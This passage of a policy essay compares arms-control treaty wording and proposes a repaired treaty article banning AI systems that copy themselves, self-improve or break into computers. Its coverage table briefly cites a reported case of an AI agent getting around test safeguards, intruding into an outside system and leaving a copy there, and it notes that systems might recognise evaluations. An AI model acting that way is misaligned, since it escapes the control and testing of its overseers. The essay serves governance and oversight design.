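One missing feature therefore keeps a weapon lawful under China's proposal but makes it illegal under the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. The M85 bomblet has a self-destruct device, and the failed 2011 protocol would have left it lawful. The 2008 treaty bans it because one shell carries dozens of M85s, each weighs far less than four kilograms, and none of them detects targets. The treaty does not ban the German SMArt 155 shell, which releases two large sensor-guided submunitions.

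The effect of a list of conditions depends on whether a weapon must meet all of them to be banned or to be exempt. Suppose half of all weapons have each of five features, and that having one feature makes a weapon no more or less likely to have another. One weapon in 32 then has all five. A ban on weapons with all five covers about 3 percent of weapons, while a ban that exempts only those weapons covers about 97 percent. Real features are not independent, so the real percentages would differ. But a sixth condition could only shrink China's ban. Adding one to the cluster munitions treaty could only extend its ban, so delegates could not narrow that treaty by asking for more conditions.

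Manufacturers seldom publish how to stop their weapons. If a ban covers only weapons proven to be impossible to stop, a weapon can escape the ban because that information is missing. Drafters can instead ban autonomous weapons by default and exempt those proven to be stoppable, which gives manufacturers a reason to publish the information.

Banning every weapon that fails China's own conditions for "acceptable" weapons would reverse its proposal in this way.

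Banning a whole category of weapons and then exempting some does not help if the exemption is generous. A draft of the failed protocol by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2011) also exempted munitions described in a technical annex, and the version that reached the Review Conference that year would have allowed newer weapons that had a single safeguard. Companies can also design around numerical limits, for example by building a weapon with nine submunitions of just over four kilograms each. The 2008 treaty partly guards against this by stating that the five features are meant to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the danger from unexploded submunitions.

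The strict exemption came with a loss of signatures. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty, including 7 of the 14 that had used cluster munitions and 17 of the 34 that had produced them, according to *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, an article on Fandom's military history wiki. Pakistan, Brazil and the major producers that remain outside the treaty opposed it.

### Purposes, quantities and lists

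The Chemical Weapons Convention makes the legality of a chemical depend on what its holder intends to do with it, a rule called the general purpose criterion. Negotiators adopted it because a ban on all dangerous chemicals would have covered chlorine, which killed soldiers at Ypres but also purifies drinking water, and because they could not list every poison that chemists might one day invent.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every such chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law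 enforcement. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, describes the treaty as one whose "default condition is prohibition".

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on types and quantities limits a government's ability to judge its own compliance. A government can claim any intention, but inspectors can tell a few grams of nerve agent, enough to test gas masks, from a stock of several tonnes. *Fundamental Provisions*, by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, describes the rule as an objective element added to the test of intent.

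The definition also applies to chemicals, munitions and equipment "together or separately". As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, each part is a chemical weapon by itself, so a state can't escape the ban by storing its empty shells in one town and the poison in another. This wording keeps the ban from being narrowed to weapons that meet several conditions at once.

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains lists of chemicals, called schedules, but they only determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors must check. Some entries cover what the OPCW calls "families" of related chemicals, so a chemist cannot escape inspection by slightly altering a molecule. Chlorine is not on the schedules. The world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, too much to inspect, and according to The Trench, no negotiator believed anyone would choose it as a weapon again. It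 was later used in attacks in Syria, which the ban covered but would have missed if it had applied only to scheduled chemicals.

An AI red line could work the same way, by prohibiting systems that copy themselves, except for listed purposes and in numbers that fit those purposes. Nobody would have to prove that a system had operated without any human involvement.

This technique's weak point is the list of permitted purposes. In 2002, Russian special forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre with an aerosol of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, which killed 125 people. Whether the permitted purpose of "law enforcement" covered this remained in dispute until December 2021, when the treaty's members adopted OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which rejects such use. Fifty-two states sponsored it (OPCW, 2021),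 and it passed by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, with China and Russia voting against (Arms Control Association, *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*).

Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained to the news agency TASS that the decision did not name the chemicals it was meant to ban. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming and medicine. His complaint applies equally to the general purpose criterion, which works because it names no chemicals. But the decision did leave gaps, as Michael Crowley and Malcolm Dando pointed out in a *Science* article quoted in Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches*. It covers only aerosols and not, for example, dart guns. They also warned that the ten opponents may not feel bound by it.

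### Functions, effects and alternatives

A manufacturer can describe a weapon as anti-radar and still sell it to an army that uses it against infantry. The ICRC (2026) proposed a ban that would cover this case, because it applies to weapons "designed or used" to target people. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, proposed a similar ban on weapons that target people by design or in practice.

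A prohibition needs to cover both how a weapon is designed and how it is used. Inspectors can examine a design before anyone is hurt, whereas use becomes visible only afterwards. A definition based only on use would also be unstable. Lundgren and Wood give the example of an armed autonomous drone on a reconnaissance flight, which would stop being an autonomous weapon during the mission and become one again if its operators switched it to attack.

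Definitions by function can also cover too much. Lundgren and Wood note that a chatbot sent to influence foreign civilians "selects" people online and "engages" them with messages, so it could count as an autonomous weapon under the common definition. They also found a smaller gap in that a broken weapon falls outside the definition because it no longer "can" select targets. They would add "if properly functioning". An AI red line against self-copying needs a similar clause, or a developer could evade it by disabling that ability on the day of the inspection.

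The most direct way to fix a definition that requires several features at once is to replace "and" with "or", but doing this for every feature would ban far too much. Drafters could instead ban any weapon with at least three of China's five features. This rule would cover both learning swarms in the coverage test and leave the Phalanx and the drone with terminal guidance lawful. Whether it covered the other four existing weapons would depend on how their disputed entries were resolved. The rule would also cover an unarmed reconnaissance swarm that learned, had no human control and ignored recall signals, even though it could not hurt anyone.

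A better rule would ban any device that has both lethality and autonomy, which make it an autonomous weapon, plus at least one of the other three features. This rule gives the same results for the weapons in the test and leaves out the unarmed swarm. It is harder to explain in a speech, and diplomats would still have to agree on what autonomy means.

Drafters can reduce overlap with existing law by deleting words such as "unlawful" and "indiscriminate" from the definition and describing the conduct itself. For example, a ban on weapons that select people as targets adds to existing law, but it would add almost nothing if it covered only weapons that do so unlawfully.

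### Named systems and leftover systems

Governments could attach a coverage test to the treaty as an annex that lists real systems and whether the prohibition covers each one. This would make the prohibition harder to reinterpret later. If the annex listed the Harpy as covered, for example, no party could plausibly argue that launching a Harpy counts as human control over its "entire process".

The cluster munitions treaty is a partial precedent for a coverage test. Each party must report the type, quantity and technical characteristics of its cluster munitions, with colour photographs, within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it. It must then update the report by 30 April each year. But states report only after they have joined, and a coverage test is more useful before the vote, while governments can still change the wording.

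The annex should also name systems that remain lawful. According to Lundgren and Wood, the common definition of autonomous weapons includes missile interceptors, and many governments would reject a ban that seemed to outlaw their ships' defences. The cluster munitions treaty addresses one such worry with a single sentence excluding mines.

Listing specific systems in a ban has disadvantages. Governments won't discuss secret weapons, and manufacturers can rename a product or change it slightly. People may also come to treat the list as the whole ban. The Trench reports that Russia tends to emphasize the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules over its general purpose criterion, even though the convention's annex expressly states that the schedules are not a definition. An annex on AI or autonomous weapons would need the same statement, and it should describe families of systems as well as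 individual ones.

A regulated tier should cover every weapon within the treaty's scope that the ban does not. One sentence would close the gap between China's two classes: "Every autonomous weapon that Article 1 does not prohibit is subject to Article 2." The Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to this. Its controls loosen in stages from the most dangerous chemicals to common industrial ones, and companies must report even some unlisted chemicals above certain quantities.

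A treaty that bans some weapons and regulates others would need a larger bureaucracy. It might also give some legitimacy to the regulated weapons, as Kania feared. States would try to get their systems moved from the banned tier to the regulated one. The treaty could discourage this by applying the ban to any disputed system until the dispute is resolved.

### Development, later changes and interpretation

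Parties to the cluster munitions treaty promise never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons, or to help anyone else do so. They must destroy their stocks within eight years, unless other parties vote to extend the deadline. They may keep only the minimum number "absolutely necessary" for training and for developing countermeasures. A ban this wide stops a government from preparing a weapon in peacetime and then leaving the treaty to use it when war comes.

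Banning development has a greater drawback for AI than for munitions. A laboratory may discover only through testing that a model can copy itself, and punishing the discovery would discourage testing. The laboratory should instead be required to secure the system and report the result. Because a developer could call a long project a test, this exception needs limits on where the system runs and for how long.

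Review clauses can protect a ban from a single veto. Two-thirds of the parties voting at an amendment conference can amend the cluster munitions treaty, but the change binds only states that accept it. This protects reluctant parties but can leave members with different obligations. The two-thirds rule also allows amendments that weaken the ban. To prevent that, a clause could let a majority add prohibitions but not remove them. The Paris Agreement on climate change has a mild version of this, since each country's new climate plan is supposed to go further than its last. But governments dislike obligations that can only grow, and no clause can stop all the parties from agreeing to replace a treaty with a weaker one.

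In the 2021 chemical decision, a majority narrowed an exception by interpreting the treaty instead of amending it. This is faster, but the outvoted states can deny that the interpretation binds them.

Reservations let a state accept a treaty while exempting itself from part of it. Many parties to the Geneva Protocol made them, but the cluster munitions treaty forbids them, so a state that will not accept one article must stay out or leave. A state that leaves must fully explain its reasons and wait six months. If it is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

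Removing a self-judging clause is pointless unless someone other than the accused government can judge whether it has complied. Under the cluster munitions treaty, one party may ask another to clarify its conduct, and the other must answer within 28 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the party that asked can take the matter to a meeting of the parties. But the treaty has no inspectors, so the accused government controls most of the evidence. The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, but governments must let foreigners into their factories.

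An AI prohibition would need evaluators with access to the systems themselves, and developers would worry about exposing trade secrets. It would also need incident reports, because evaluators cannot foresee every failure. Automatic punishment would encourage companies to hide incidents, so a treaty could treat a prompt report as evidence of good faith and punish concealment more severely than the incident itself.

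### Choosing a forum and asking for a sacrifice

Good drafting helps little if a single government can remove it from the text. The mandate that runs until 2028 requires consensus, so China can insist on its five features and Russia can refuse any prohibition. Talks that require consensus have sometimes produced a real ban, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995.

The Convention offers a way around part of the problem. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agrees, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 66 parties ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. By the middle of the November conference, 98 states favoured binding rules, according to the campaign's *98 States support a legally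 binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. An open conference would also address a complaint from that week, when Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of non-member states, as Antena 3 relayed.

A government may be willing to negotiate but unwilling to override Russia and the United States. Article 8 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also requires a conference negotiating new protocols to adopt them in the same manner as the Convention itself. States adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980, so an objector could lose its veto over starting negotiations and still claim one over the result.

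Willing states can instead make a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to do the same for autonomous weapons. States that stay out of such a treaty sometimes still adjust to it. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States never ratified the landmine treaty but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stocks. In 2024, however, it approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

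Even a well-worded treaty can have little effect if the states that have the weapons don't join. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Landmines were different because dozens of ordinary armies had them. Advanced AI looks more like nuclear weapons, since most of the leading developers are in a few countries. When drafters test a treaty's coverage, they should therefore also count how many of the systems on the list belong to states that are likely to join. If none do, the treaty can still restrict which foreign AI products its members buy, but it won't directly stop anyone from building them.

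In any forum, governments could ask each endorser of a prohibition to name one system or practice that it will give up. This question is useful because they can ask it without agreeing on definitions. China, for instance, could name an existing or planned weapon that its ban would cover. If it could name none, it might reply that the ban is a precaution, and the others could then ask it to forbid the development of such weapons at home.

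A government could name something it was about to scrap anyway, as critics suspected producers of doing with their 2011 offer. It might also have honest reasons to keep a programme secret. Its answer therefore can't prove whether it is sincere, but if it refused to name anything at all, other governments would have reason not to concede much for the endorsement.

### Objections to broad definitions

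A serious objection to broad definitions is that they drive away the states that matter most. The strictest provisions of the cluster munitions treaty, for example, bind the countries that were willing to accept them, but countries outside the treaty hold the largest stocks. To keep American allies in the treaty, its drafters allowed parties to join military operations with non-parties that use cluster munitions, as long as the parties don't use the weapons themselves or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is theirs.

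The risk of losing a military power's signature is a weak reason to accept a hollow prohibition. If a ban covers nothing that the power has or wants, its signature removes no weapons, and very little is lost without it. Drafters should give up breadth only in exchange for some real restraint. For example, they might accept a narrower ban that covers one important weapon and binds all its producers, or offer reluctant states a protocol with fewer obligations.

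The risk of banning harmless systems is a better reason for caution. A government whose missile defences or office software fall under a ban will either refuse to join it or ignore it, and routine breaches make serious ones easier to excuse. Strict exemptions can solve this, but they take time to write and need revision as technology changes.

Broad bans also create pressure for wide exceptions, and the Moscow siege shows where these can lead. The EU avoided a fight over military systems by leaving them out of its AI Act. An exception is easier to control if a system must meet several conditions to qualify, someone outside the government checks that it does, and the exception expires unless the parties renew it.

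### Repairing the red line on self-copying AI

Drafters can repair the emptied article by first replacing "without any human involvement at any stage" with "without specific human approval" and defining approval, so that switching a system on no longer exempts everything it does afterwards. They can then make copying, improvement and intrusion alternatives, so that the article no longer requires all three. Finally, they can delete "unlawful" and "causing serious harm" and restore development and deployment to the list of prohibited acts.

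The text so far would ban too much, including an AI agent that starts extra copies of itself in its developer's data centre and a spam filter that retrains itself every night. Both need an exemption. As in the cluster munitions treaty, a system must meet every condition to qualify. The remaining paragraphs close the gap between banned and lawful systems, change who has the power to judge, and protect the text from later narrowing.

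> 1. No state shall develop, deploy or use, or allow others to develop, deploy or use, an AI system that does, or under its normal operating conditions can do, any of the following without specific human approval: (a) copy itself to another computer; (b) make itself more capable, or build an AI system at least as capable as itself; (c) enter a computer without the owner's permission.
>
> 2. Approval is specific only if a named person knows what the system is about to do, permits that act beforehand and can stop it.
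>
> 3. Paragraph 1 does not apply to a copy, change or new system that meets all of these conditions: (a) it stays on computers that its operator controls; (b) it serves a task set by a person, in no more copies than the task needs; (c) people have already tested all its abilities; (d) a person can stop or undo it at any time.
>
> 4. Any other AI system that can do an act listed in paragraph 1 may run only if a person can stop it at any time and its operator keeps records open to the evaluators.
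>
> 5. Evaluators whom the parties appoint jointly shall decide whether paragraph 1 covers a system. Developers shall report any breach to the evaluators within three days and stop the system until the evaluators have examined it. A developer does not breach paragraph 1 if it discovers in an isolated test that a system can do a listed act, secures the system and reports the result.
>
> 6. No state may make reservations. Two-thirds of the parties may add acts to paragraph 1 or conditions to paragraph 3, but may not remove any.
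>
> 7. On joining, each state shall name at least one system or practice that it will end or change.

Paragraph 6 relies on the fact that adding an act to paragraph 1 or a condition to paragraph 3 widens the ban. A new condition in paragraph 3 does so because systems must meet it to escape the ban, and fewer will.

The coverage test below repeats the five earlier cases and adds three that could show whether the new text is too broad.

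| Case | Emptied article | Repaired article |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2026: an AI agent gets around a test's safeguards and enters an outside system without permission | Not covered | Covered |
| The same agent leaves a working copy of itself there | Not covered | Covered |
| Told to improve a model, an agent builds a stronger successor and nobody reviews the changes | Not covered | Covered: a general instruction is not specific approval |
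| An agent starts extra instances of itself in its developer's data centre to finish a task | Not covered | Exempt if it meets all four conditions; regulated |
| With no human involvement at all, a system breaks into computers, copies and improves itself there and causes serious harm while a state is using it | Covered, if the state agrees | Covered |
| A spam filter retrains itself every night | Not covered | Exempt if it meets all four conditions; regulated if it remains as capable |
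| An intelligence agency approves an AI agent's break-in to one named computer | Not covered | Regulated, not banned |
| A coding agent on public sale could break into computers if its safeguards failed | Not covered | Disputed until the evaluators test it |

Unlike the original, the repaired article would require developers to change what they do. A laboratory could not leave agents to improve a model for a week and look only at the result. Someone would have to approve each change that made the model more capable. This would slow the work, and the laboratory might lose its lead over a foreign rival.

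The last two rows show where governments would resist. No intelligence agency would willingly open its records to foreign evaluators, so its government would ask for a security exemption. Drafters could exempt intelligence agencies from the record-keeping in paragraph 4 but not from the ban in paragraph 1. The coding agent is a harder case, since a strict evaluator might find that a popular product breaches the ban. Its makers would call the text unworkable, and they might be right if no safeguard could satisfy the evaluators. A transition period would give them time to improve the safeguards, but the product would stay on sale in the meantime.

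### What wording cannot cure

A definition cannot reveal a hidden system. Inspectors can look for missile silos and chemical plants, but a developer can keep an AI model on a few drives and run it in an ordinary data centre. The repaired article works only if evaluators learn that a system exists, get honest access to it, and test it without the system recognizing the tests. If any of these conditions fails, a state can appear to comply while violating the prohibition.

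People will still disagree about when a model becomes "more capable" and how much a named person must know before giving approval. If an engineer approves hundreds of changes a day without reading them, the record will still show full compliance. Evaluators can reject such approvals, but they need enough staff and independence, and governments control their budgets.

Wording also cannot make states willing to enforce a ban. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and accepted its broad definition, its ban on reservations and its inspectors. Syrian forces then used chlorine in attacks. Because the definition covered chlorine, Syria had to deny the attacks rather than defend them as lawful, and the other parties suspended its voting rights in 2021, several years after the attacks had ended.
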